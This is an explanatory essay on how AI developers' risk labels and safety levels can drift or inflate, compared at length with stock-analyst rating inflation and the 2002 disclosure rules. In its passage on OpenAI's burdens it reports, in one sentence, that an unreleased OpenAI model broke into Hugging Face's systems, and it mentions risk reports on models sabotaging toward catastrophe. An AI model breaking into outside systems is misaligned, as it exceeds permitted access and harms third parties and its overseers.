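# Drift and inflation in AI risk labels and safety levels

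## What AI risk labels are and how they can drift

An AI risk label is a word or tier that the developer of a large AI model publishes to sum up how dangerous the model is. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rates its models "High" or "Critical" for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, numbers its protections by "AI Safety Level", with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2, and describes the remaining danger in phrases such as "low" and "very low". Each label summarizes a long document of tests and argument, but a busy journalist, customer or legislator may read little beyond the label.

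Stock analysts have long summed up companies in a similar way, with "buy", "hold" and "sell", and "buy" became so common that investors could learn little from it. It is an open question whether AI risk labels are losing information in the same way, and whether their readers correct for it. Answering it requires being clear about what each label describes, because a change in a model's abilities can look like a change in its danger, and the two often don't change together.

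### Capability, safeguards and residual risk

Some labels describe what a model can do. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity when it released the model in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. A rating like this means that a model has reached a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

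Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures that reduce the danger from a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users do, limit who gets access and guard the model's files against theft. ASL-3 is a label for a set of such measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, uses ASL labels to distinguish the protections that Anthropic maintains for its existing models.

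Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account, and its labels tend to be phrases. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses "very low, but not fully negligible" for the chance that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

"High capability" and "high risk" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reported both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". One can doubt the judgement about safeguards, but it does not contradict the one about capability. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explained that an ordinary user cannot simply ask Astra to attack a hardened system, because the standard version refuses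 to write even proof-of-concept exploits and OpenAI initially limited the advanced functions to a group of testers. A much weaker model with no safeguards might pose more risk.

Readers easily mistake a claim about a model's capability for a claim about its risk. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach "'high' levels of cybersecurity capability". Axios reported this under the headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The confusion comes partly from OpenAI's own vocabulary. In its original framework, OpenAI (2023) used "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" for levels of risk, scored once before safeguards and once after, so anyone who learned the scale then had good reason to read "high" as "high risk".

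### Who assigns a label, and what follows from it

The developer assigns the label based on its own evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether it is adequate.

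Outsiders have so far played a limited part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives METR's own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. More often, an outside reviewer starts from the developer's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though the review appeared without redactions. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it began hosting assessors from METR and three other groups, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but the 2025 framework leaves the choice of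 tier with OpenAI.

Most labels appear in a system card, the document of test results and risk labels that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for capabilities and safeguards, which helps a careful reader keep them apart. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, each covering several models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates each step of its argument in words. It rates some expected harms "low", and particular ways a model might have gone wrong "very unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

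A label can oblige its issuer to act. When OpenAI finds that a model has High capability, its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release. Critical capability also requires such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what would meet that standard. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, "activating the associated safeguards".

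### Four kinds of drift

Label drift is any undisclosed change over time in what a reader can learn from a label. It takes four forms, illustrated here with a hypothetical developer that rates every model Low, Moderate, High or Extreme for its usefulness to hackers.

*Compression* occurs when most cases end up in one or two tiers, so that the label no longer separates them. Suppose the developer's first twenty models fall fairly evenly across the four tiers, and nineteen of the next twenty are rated Moderate, although their test scores vary as widely as before. Anyone could then guess "Moderate" without opening the system card and almost always be right. Compression can occur even on an honest scale, if all the models pass the top threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's labels for the two GPT-6.2 models. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology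 and chemistry, and they differ only in their ratings for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Regulators required stockbrokers to publish the share of all ratings that falls in each category, a remedy called distribution disclosure, which targets compression directly.

*Euphemism* replaces a harsher word with a milder one for the same finding. For example, the imaginary developer renames its top tier from "Extreme" to "Enhanced Care" without changing the tests, the scores or the required precautions. Readers who compare the old and new system cards can see that only the name changed, but those who see only the new card will probably worry less.

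A *moved standard* occurs when a developer keeps a risk label but changes the evidence required for it. For example, a model might be rated High one year for completing ten of twenty hacking tasks. The next year, the developer quietly raises the threshold for High to sixteen, so a model that completes fourteen is rated Moderate. A chart of the published labels would show danger falling even though the models' hacking ability had risen.

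A *changed consequence* means that the issuer must do more or less than before when it assigns the same label. Suppose a developer used to hold back any model rated High until an outside team had tried to break its safeguards, but now requires only an internal review. The threshold for High has not changed and the model may deserve its rating, but a customer who relied on High to guarantee an outside test is now mistaken. This kind of drift can also look like candour, because a developer that has to do less after rating a model High has less reason to avoid the rating and may give it more often.

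### Which way inflation runs

Inflation is drift towards the more flattering label. For a stock, that is the highest rating, "buy". For an AI model's risk, it is the lowest rating, since developers would rather report a low risk than a high one, so an inflated risk rating is one that is too *low*. For safeguards, a higher safety level suggests better protection, so inflation would mean applying the label ASL-3 to weaker measures than it used to require.

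Risk labels should change in response to new evidence, so not every change is drift. For example, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Labels can also drift towards alarm, so that the same evidence gets a more severe label. The most likely cause is a change in the burden of proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September, after further testing, OpenAI believed that the model met the threshold. Readers could tell the suspicion from the finding because OpenAI worded them differently. If OpenAI had announced "Critical" on both dates,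 a later model given that label on suspicion alone would have looked as dangerous as one given it after testing.

A revised definition is also not drift if the developer discloses it and readers can convert old labels into new ones, as when a forecaster switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius. But a disclosed change can still lose detail that readers can't recover. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium tiers, openly explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in the work. If the High threshold otherwise stayed the same, readers can convert an old Low or Medium into "below High", but they can't tell whether a new "below High" would have been Low or Medium.

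### What must hold for the comparison with stock analysts

AI risk labels may drift as analysts' ratings did, but this is a hypothesis to test. It could be right if issuers gain from a flattering label, a harsh label harms them, the standards are loose, and some readers take the label literally. Each condition holds to some extent, and the differences between AI labels and analysts' ratings deserve as much attention as the similarities.

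Unlike an analyst, who rates other people's companies, an AI developer rates its own product, so its interest in a favorable rating is if anything more direct. But a high capability rating may also help sell the model. OpenAI opened its safety summary for Astra by calling it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and reported the Critical rating in the next sentence. To a company buying software to find its own security holes, "Critical" may sound like a recommendation. No one markets a model by its high residual risk, so if developers do inflate their ratings, one would expect this to show in how they describe residual risk before it shows in their capability tiers.

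A harsh risk label places real burdens on a developer and its users, though these are hard to separate from the effects of other events. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and warned users that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing load and had become mandatory for reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the most capable models. The label was not the only reason for these measures. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both that incident and the possible Critical rating as evidence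 of growing risk. OpenAI also responded by starting to rewrite the framework that defines "Critical" and sets what the rating triggers. Such a rewrite may be sound, but it can also change the standard for a rating and the consequences that follow from it.

The standards leave plenty of room for judgement. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance for its automated tests, but its decision on a threshold also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". According to the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Some of this looseness is unavoidable because tests become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into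 working attacks. Some of the problems might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Replacing tests in this way keeps them informative but makes a developer's old and new labels harder to compare. Errors in the labels can also be hard to detect. A "very low" rating for catastrophic risk can be badly wrong for years without any event revealing it, whereas a stock analyst's rating can eventually be checked against the share price.

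The Axios report shows that some readers, even professionals, take the word literally. Axios also described Critical as the level at which models "are unsafe to be released publicly", and nine months later OpenAI released a Critical model, which the framework allowed if the safeguards were good enough. But both readings overstate the danger. Inflation does harm when readers take "low" at face value instead of discounting for who wrote it (known as debiasing), and neither reading is evidence of that mistake.

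## How stock recommendations became inflated

Stock ratings are an unusually well-documented case of inflated labels. The analysts who write them work for brokerage firms, which earn money when clients trade. A typical analyst follows about ten companies, forecasts their earnings and rates each stock, usually on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". In the 1990s the two lowest ratings became rare, and some research groups stopped using them.

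### The record before 2002

*Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?*, by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, has the largest count for the early years, covering 361,620 records from 269 brokerage houses between 1985 and 1996. Excluding records in which an analyst dropped a company, 54.1% of the ratings were buys or strong buys, 39.5% were holds and 6.5% were sells or strong sells. The average rating also became more favorable, going from 2.37 in 1986 to 2.04 in 1996 on a scale where 1 means strong buy and 5 means strong sell.

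Counts covering later years found fewer sell ratings. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) examined 112,694 ratings from February 1994 to December 2002 and found that 4.6% were sells or strong sells. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* (Mola and Guidolin, 2007) puts the share of "underperform" or "sell" ratings at 4% for 1995 to 2001. Its own sample pairs brokers with stocks they already covered in 1994, giving 16,824 pairs, so it leaves out the internet companies that joined the market later. For 1999, IR Impact's *Misfits or mavens?* (2000) reported 125 "pure sells" among 33,169 recommendations, or about 0.4%. Laura Unger of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, cited a survey in which 99.1% of recommendations in 2000 were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold", according to the SEC's text of her speech.

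These figures don't show a single downward trend, because the databases draw on different brokers and a count of "pure sells" presumably leaves out milder negative ratings such as "reduce". But sells make up no more than 7% in any of them. Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006) found in *Buys, holds, and sells* that the share of buys rose substantially from 1996 to 2000. It peaked at 74% in June 2000, according to LeCompte's summary of their work.

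By 1999, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, was complaining that buy recommendations outnumbered sells by 8 to 1, up from roughly 1 to 1 in the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Analysts' Rosy Reports Draw SEC Chief's Fire* reported that only two of the 134 new or revised ratings on a typical day were sells. Barber and colleagues' data for 1985 to 1996 also give a ratio of about 8 to 1, but they start too late to check the earlier ratio.

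Some of this shift may reflect better companies rather than drift. Levitt conceded that the rising market had "something to do with this lopsidedness". The mix of companies also changed. The database that Barber and colleagues used covered 2,989 firms in 1986 and 5,628 in 1996, and the number of analysts more than doubled, so the average rating could have moved without any analyst relaxing a standard. The ratings are harder to explain this way after the market fell in 2000. By the SEC's account, the Nasdaq index dropped 60% that year while fewer than 1% of recommendations were sells. Some stocks may have become bargains as prices fell, but it is hard to believe that more than 99% were worth keeping.

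The ratings remained informative despite inflation. Barber and colleagues sorted stocks by their average rating each day and measured what an investor would have earned from each group between 1986 and 1996. The best-rated stocks returned 18.8% a year and the worst-rated 5.8%, against 14.5% for the market. Trading costs would have wiped out the advantage of acting on every rating change, but investors could still learn more from comparing stocks' ratings than from reading "buy" as an absolute judgement.

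### When "hold" meant "sell"

As "sell" ratings became rare, analysts used milder labels to give the same advice. Stephen McClellan, a former analyst, said in Kiplinger's *Decoding Wall Street's Ratings* that a cut from "buy" to "neutral" or "hold" is "a very strong sell". By the same logic, a rise from "sell" to "neutral" is a strong buy. Analysts could also use the middle label "market perform", which literally predicts that a stock will do as well as the market, as a polite warning.

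The records in the Barber database support McClellan. Analysts cut stocks from "buy" or "strong buy" to "hold" 34,468 times, but to "sell" or "strong sell" only 3,160 times. Over the three days around a cut from "strong buy" to "hold", the stock lost 2.2% relative to the market. For cuts all the way to "sell" or "strong sell", the loss averaged about 2.3% across the two ratings. At least some investors had learned that what mattered was whether a stock lost its buy rating.

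Using "hold" as a euphemism for "sell" also changed the standard for a "hold" rating. Once the rating covers both stocks an analyst would keep and stocks an analyst would get rid of, readers can't tell them apart by the label alone. Informed readers look at how the rating has changed. A downgrade from "buy" to "hold" is a warning, but a "hold" that has been in place for years may be meant literally. A newcomer who sees only today's label can't make this distinction.

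An analyst who had lost faith in a company could also stop covering it instead of rating it "sell". Analysts dropped coverage of stocks they had rated "buy" or "strong buy" 17,979 times, nearly six times as often as they downgraded such stocks to "sell". Many of those cases will have had routine causes, such as an analyst changing jobs.

### Why analysts leaned towards "buy"

Underwriting was the incentive that attracted the most attention. Investment banks earned large fees for underwriting companies' shares, which means organising their sale to the public, and many also employed analysts who rated the same companies. SEC staff reviewed such firms and found that analysts "always issued positive research" when their own firm had underwritten a company's first public share sale, according to Investment Executive's *SEC chief addresses U.S. Congress on analyst conflicts of interest*.

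The best-known case is Henry Blodget, who led internet research at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Merrill rated stocks from 1 ("Buy") through "Accumulate", "Neutral" and "Reduce" to 5 ("Sell"). According to the SEC's complaint against Blodget, he gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and May 2001. According to an affidavit from New York's attorney general, Merrill courted the internet company GoTo.com for banking business by promising that the research group would start covering it. Given the group's habits, that amounted to a tacit promise of favorable coverage. CNN Money (2002), citing the affidavit, also reported that Blodget's pay rose from $3 million to $12 million soon after he listed his group's contributions.

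The attorney general blamed pressure from both bankers and clients for the disappearance of the two lowest ratings. According to Moss Gilmore Law's *Rise and Fall of a Rock Star*, which quotes the affidavit, Blodget once threatened to start rating stocks as his group saw them, "no matter what the ancillary business consequences are". The threat implies that the group had not been doing so already. However, a prosecutor selected this evidence from the firm's correspondence, and it concerns one research group at the height of a bubble.

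Analysts whose firms did no underwriting faced other pressures. Company managers telephoned to complain about low ratings, and some stopped talking to the analysts who gave them, so an analyst could lose a valuable source. A "buy" also tended to bring in more trading commissions than a "sell", because any client with money can act on it. A "sell" is useful mainly to clients who already own the stock, since many investors find it difficult to bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares. Sallie Krawcheck, who ran the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, told Institutional Investor that large investors had called to demand that she fire an analyst who had put a sell rating on a stock they held. The same article reports that in the year before Morgan Stanley overhauled its rating scale, 64% of its ratings were buys, 36% were holds and none were sells.

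Mola and Guidolin found a related pressure inside financial groups that run mutual funds. Analysts were 32% more likely to issue favorable recommendations on stocks that their own group's funds held, and the tendency grew with the size of the holding.

Analysts could also favor "buy" ratings without any outside pressure, because they have some say in which companies they cover and tend to choose those whose prospects they like. If ten analysts look at a company and only the three most impressed decide to follow it, the published ratings will be favorable even though all three are sincere. The ratings will also be too favorable on average, unless the three take into account that the other seven were less impressed. Economists call this the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the prize is worth. Slate's *Why Wall Street Hates the S Word* (2004) used this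 kind of selection to argue that the conflict with banking could not be the only cause of favorable ratings.

The following figures from Malmendier and Shanthikumar help show how much of the inflation underwriting explains. An analyst counts as "affiliated" with a company if the analyst's bank was a lead or co-underwriter of the company's first share sale in the past five years, or of a later one in the past two. The last row is a subset of the one above it.

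| Analyst's relation to underwriting | Ratings | Buy or strong buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the rated company | 5,821 | 71.9% | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| Not affiliated with the rated company | 106,873 | 58.4% | 36.9% | 4.7% |
| Broker underwrote no securities from 1987 to 2002 | 6,250 | 55.2% | 36.7% | 8.1% |

Affiliated analysts clearly gave more favorable ratings, but brokers with no underwriting business still issued almost seven buys for every sell, so the underwriting conflict explains only part of the imbalance. Commissions, access to managers and selection could all contribute to the rest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also report that researchers disagree about the cause. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) concluded that the wish to generate trades, not underwriting, drove the upward slant. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) found that analysts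 failed to win underwriting business with their favorable ratings.

Selection matters for AI risk labels too. If a developer publishes labels only for models it is willing to release, most of the labels may be reassuring even if none are slanted.

### Deliberate slant or honest optimism

A lopsided distribution of ratings cannot show whether analysts believed them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar investigated this by comparing analysts' ratings of a company with their forecasts of its earnings per share. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should err upwards in both, while one who slants on purpose should do so where it benefits them.

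Analysts' ratings and forecasts had different audiences. Small investors tended to act on ratings and ignore changes in forecasts, while large investors discounted the ratings and traded on the forecasts. Company managers liked high ratings, but shortly before announcing results they preferred low forecasts, so that they could announce that the company had beaten expectations. A strategic analyst therefore issues a high rating with a modest forecast, which is hard to explain as simple enthusiasm for the company.

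Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether an analyst with an unusually favorable rating on a stock also had an unusually high forecast for it. They measured how far each rating and forecast was above or below the consensus, the average of analysts' current views on that stock. They limited this comparison to companies that had recently sold shares and to forecasts from the last 80 days before the annual results.

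Across 6,640 forecasts by unaffiliated analysts, more favorable ratings went with slightly higher forecasts, but the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. Across 440 forecasts by affiliated analysts, the more favorable the rating, the lower the same analyst's forecast. The average forecast in the sample was a little below consensus. When a rating was more optimistic by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), that shortfall was about 5% smaller for unaffiliated analysts and about 58% larger for affiliated analysts.

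To check whether affiliated analysts were simply a different sort of person, the researchers repeated the test on analysts who were affiliated with some of the companies they covered and unaffiliated with others at the same time. The negative relation for the affiliated stocks was almost identical to that in the original test.

The timing of rating changes supports the same conclusion. Affiliated analysts took 68 days longer than unaffiliated ones to downgrade a stock, but only 8 days longer to upgrade it. They revised their forecasts at nearly the same pace as everyone else, so they knew the bad news but delayed changing the rating. This is perhaps the most persuasive evidence in the study, because it does not depend on the small sample behind the main correlation.

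That correlation is fragile. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a test for a negative relation only (p = 0.03), but would narrowly miss in a test that allowed for either direction. The researchers had a reason to test for a negative relation, since their theory predicted one, but a sample larger than 440 forecasts would be more convincing.

An analyst can also honestly combine a high rating with a low forecast, by expecting a company to have a poor year but thinking its shares are worth more than their price. It is less clear why this should happen mainly when the analyst's bank has underwritten the company. The forecast may not be the analyst's true opinion either, since analysts may lower forecasts to please managers who want a target they can beat.

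Estimates of how many analysts slanted their ratings depend on the measure used. In the 2009 draft, 76% of observations showed signs of deliberate slant when the two kinds of optimism were compared directly, and 52% did when earnings and growth forecasts were converted into the ratings they implied. The published version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), keeps the general conclusion that deliberate slant was common and related to analysts' incentives, but the draft's percentages are best treated as rough.

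The use of the consensus as a benchmark is a more important limitation for the study of drift. If every analyst inflates a rating by one step, the consensus rises by one step too, and nobody stands out. The design can find analysts who slant their ratings more than their colleagues do, but it can't measure the inflation they all share. Competition does not seem to remove this shared inflation. In an earlier draft, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) found that affiliated analysts gave *more* favorable ratings to stocks that many other analysts covered.

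Some favorable ratings from analysts with a conflict of interest were also good advice. Mola and Guidolin found that stocks rated "strong buy" by analysts whose own group held them in its mutual funds went on to earn 14.6% a year, compared with 11.1% for other analysts' strong buys. The funds, the analysts or both may have had useful information about those stocks. A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect a favorable label, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong.

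Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who slanted their advice by combining high ratings with low forecasts made those forecasts less accurate. But slanting also helped them stay at their firm or avoid demotion, so the loss of accuracy may not have deterred them much.

An auditor can apply this design to AI by comparing a developer's labels with the test results in the same system cards. If the labels become milder but the results do not, the difference deserves an explanation.

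### Why free talk produces coarse categories

Investors knew that analysts had something to gain. Economic theory gives several explanations for why investors did not simply subtract the slant and recover the truth. These explanations differ in what they assume about the reader and about what analysts lose by exaggerating.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, considered the hardest case for an issuer, in which exaggeration carries no penalty but the reader is rational and knows exactly how large the issuer's bias is. Suppose that a stock's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the analyst wants investors to think it is 10 points better than it is. If investors believed the analyst's number, an analyst who saw 50 would report 60. Investors would learn to subtract 10, and the analyst would then report 70. Because this escalation would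 continue, precise numbers could not remain credible.

Two broad categories can remain informative, though. If "sell" covers 0 to 30 and "buy" covers 30 to 100, investors who hear "sell" will estimate the quality at 15, the middle of the range, and those who hear "buy" will estimate it at 65. An analyst who sees 30 wants investors to believe 40. That is halfway between 15 and 65, so the analyst is indifferent between the two words. An analyst who sees 20 wants investors to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65. This analyst honestly says "sell" because "buy" would exaggerate the quality too much.

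If the bias is *b* points on this scale, each category must be 4*b* points wider than the one below it. At most *N* categories are possible, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 100. A bias of 10 allows two categories, 5 allows three, and 1 allows seven. If the bias is 25 or more, only one category remains and the label conveys no information.

So the most favorable category is the widest. With a bias of 5, it runs from about 47 to 100, more than half the scale. We would therefore expect many "buy" ratings and few "sell" ratings even if nobody is fooled. Rational readers in Crawford and Sobel's model lose detail but are not misled on average, because they know what each word covers, so the model explains compression but not deception.

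Investors often don't know whether a particular analyst is slanted. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, built this uncertainty into the model. They showed that any doubt about an analyst's motives prevents the analyst from conveying everything they know, and that broad rating categories can arise as a result. Under certain conditions an honest analyst can convey bad news credibly, but never good news, because a slanted analyst would imitate an honest "strong buy" but has no reason to imitate an honest "sell".

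The corresponding prediction for AI is that readers can trust a "high risk" label more than a "low risk" one. This holds only where the developer gains nothing from the more severe label, but a high capability rating may help sell a model.

### Costly lies and credulous readers

An analyst who calls a failing company a "strong buy" risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, and some readers will take the words literally. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk*, studied both possibilities and predicted inflated language. In their model, the issuer of a recommendation reports something better than the truth, sophisticated readers infer what the issuer really saw, and credulous readers are deceived.

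Once readers correct for inflation, it is hard for any one analyst to stop inflating. Suppose that every analyst adds 10 points and that experienced readers subtract 10. If one analyst reports honestly and gives a stock of quality 50 a score of 50, those readers will still subtract 10 and conclude that its quality is 40, so the company will look worse than it is. Even an analyst who dislikes exaggerating therefore has a reason to inflate scores as long as readers expect it.

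Sophisticated readers can fully correct for inflation only if the scale has no upper limit, so that there is always a higher rating to report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) found that when a scale has a top, as rating scales do, some of the best cases end up together on the highest messages, however strong the disincentive to lie. Once a merely good company is rated "strong buy", there is no higher rating for an excellent one. Inflation then compresses the ratings, and even a sophisticated reader can't tell the two companies apart by their ratings.

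These models describe a settled state, so they can explain the changing ratings of the 1990s only if the incentives or the audience also changed. Two such changes fit the dates. Critics of Wall Street told the Los Angeles Times that competition for investment banking fees had intensified, which would raise the reward for flattering ratings. The audience also seems to have grown less expert. Federal Reserve survey figures cited by Malmendier and Shanthikumar show that fewer than a third of American households owned stock in 1989 and more than half did after 2000. An inflated "buy" is more profitable when more readers take it literally. This account is plausible, but no one has measured how much of the drift it explains.

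### A worked example

In the simplest version of the argument, the evidence about each case yields a score from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, and the standard requires the harsh label at 60 or above. An issuer that gives the harsh label loses 5 units, perhaps in business. It can avoid this loss by shading the evidence, for example by choosing a more lenient test or reading the result more generously. But it loses 0.5 units for each point it shades off the score, because larger distortions take more effort and are easier to expose.

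An issuer with a score of 64 must shade by 4 points to get under the line. It loses 2 units by shading but avoids a loss of 5, so shading is worthwhile. At 76, the issuer would have to shade by 16 points and lose 8 units, so it does better to accept the harsh label. The two losses are equal at 70, where shading by 10 points loses exactly 5 units. Cases from 60 to 70 therefore get the milder label. If the scores are evenly spread, the share of harsh labels falls from 40% to 30%.

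The average score rises from 30 to 35 for cases with the milder label and from 80 to 85 for cases with the harsh one. A reader who understands the issuer's incentives can correct for this rise but still can't tell which cases the issuer labelled too mildly. One in seven of the cases with the milder label should have had the harsh one.

In general, the effective threshold is 60 plus the cost of the harsh label divided by the cost of shading one point:

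| Cost of the harsh label | Cost of shading, per point | Effective threshold | Share of harsh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 70 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 80 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 65 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 64 | 36% |

The second row is worrying for designers of AI risk labels. Doubling a label's cost, for example by attaching stricter safeguards to it, doesn't change the written standard but gives the issuer a reason to apply the label to fewer cases. A possible counterweight, shown in the third row, is to make shading harder, perhaps through outside checks on the evidence. In the last row, the harsh label brings some benefit, such as extra sales, that offsets most of its cost, and there is much less shading.

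In the example, issuers have no reason to understate a score of 30, and understating a score of 90 isn't worth it to them. The distortion is concentrated around the start of the tier that burdens them, and labels should bunch just below it. If issuers published their scores and understated them no more than they had to, the band from 55 to 60 would hold 15% of all cases instead of the 5% that an even spread implies, and the band from 60 to 70 would be empty. Stock ratings had a similar pattern, with more than a third at "hold" and very few at "sell", although many of those holds were no doubt sincere.

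For AI models, the place to look for a cluster of scores is just below any capability threshold that triggers expensive safeguards. A cluster there would still need investigation, because a developer might have deliberately kept a model's abilities below the threshold, which would make the model less dangerous. If a developer publishes only the tier and not the scores, readers can't check for a cluster. They would see only that harsh labels had become rarer, which would also happen if the models had become safer.

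## What happened when brokers had to publish their rating distributions

In 2002 American regulators tried to correct inflated stock ratings by making brokers publish how often they gave each rating. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), to which almost every American securities firm belonged, adopted Rule 2711, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) amended its Rule 472 to much the same effect. Both were private bodies with regulatory powers, and the SEC approved their rules on 10 May. By the end of the year the share of "buy" ratings had dropped sharply, and "sell" had become an ordinary rating at the largest banks. It is less clear that investors could learn more from the new ratings than from the old ones.

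### What brokers had to disclose

NASD's *Notice to Members 02-39* (2002) sets out the text of Rule 2711. Every research report had to state what percentage of all the securities the firm rated fell under "buy", "hold/neutral" and "sell". A firm could keep its own rating scale but had to translate its ratings into these three categories. For each category, the report also had to state what percentage of the companies had been the firm's investment-banking clients in the previous twelve months. The firm had to update the figures every quarter and print them on the front page or state on that page where to find them.

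Suppose a broker rates 200 companies, with 120 buys, 70 holds and 10 sells. The first row of its table shows those shares as 60%, 35% and 5%. The second row shows the percentage of companies in each category that are banking clients. If 30 of the buys, 7 of the holds and none of the sells are clients, that row reads 25%, 10% and 0%. Someone who reads a "buy" from this broker can see from the table that it rates most companies "buy" and that its banking clients are concentrated in that category. This gives the reader a reason to look further, though it doesn't prove that the ratings are slanted.

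To curb euphemism, the rule also required firms to define each rating according to the plain meaning of the word. In an example from the SEC's approval order, *NASD and NYSE Rulemaking* (2002), "hold" had to mean hold and not "sell". If a firm had rated a stock for at least a year, its report had to include a price chart marked with the date of each rating, so that readers could see how earlier advice had turned out.

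Other parts of the rule separated analysts from bankers. Bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports, and firms could not tie an analyst's pay to a particular deal or offer a company favorable research in return for business. A firm that had managed a company's first share sale had to wait 40 days before publishing research on that company. Most of these provisions took effect on 9 July 2002. The distribution tables and price charts became mandatory on 9 September, along with limits on showing draft reports to bankers and to the companies under review.

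Meanwhile, regulators were investigating the largest banks. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the resulting Global Settlement. In April 2003 ten firms agreed to more than $1.4 billion in penalties and other payments, and two more settled on similar terms in 2004. The firms had to house research and banking separately, stop basing analysts' pay even indirectly on banking revenue, and keep analysts out of pitches for banking business. The settlement was stricter than the rules in several respects, but it covered only these firms.

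### Fewer buys and more sells

Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman made the broadest count, analyzing 438,000 recommendations by 463 brokers on more than 12,000 companies between January 1996 and June 2003. The buy and sell percentages below come from the University of Michigan's summary of their work, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), and the hold percentages are the remainder.

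| Date | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, mid-2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% |

Buys had outnumbered sells by more than 35 to 1 at the peak. Three years later the ratio was less than 3 to 1.

The change was largest at the banks in the settlement. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) followed 256,469 ratings from July 1995 to December 2003 and compared the ten original settlement banks with other brokers. The comparison used only stocks that both groups rated in the same month, and averaged each group's ratings. Before the rules, the two groups' ratings were nearly the same. During 2002, the share of stocks with a negative average rating from the ten banks rose from 3% to about 20%. More than 60% were neutral by then, and the positive and negative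 shares were almost equal. The other brokers also became less positive, but they were about half as likely as the ten banks to rate a stock negatively.

GAO reviewed six studies of whether ratings became less optimistic, and five found that they did. The exception was a 2005 working paper by Leslie Boni, who sorted the settlement banks' ratings into high, medium and low and found them more optimistic afterwards. GAO noted that Boni had not controlled for differences between analysts. The sorting may also have affected the result, because when a bank merges "strong buy" and "buy" into a single "outperform", more stocks end up in its highest category, even if its analysts have become less optimistic.

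### New scales on the eve of disclosure

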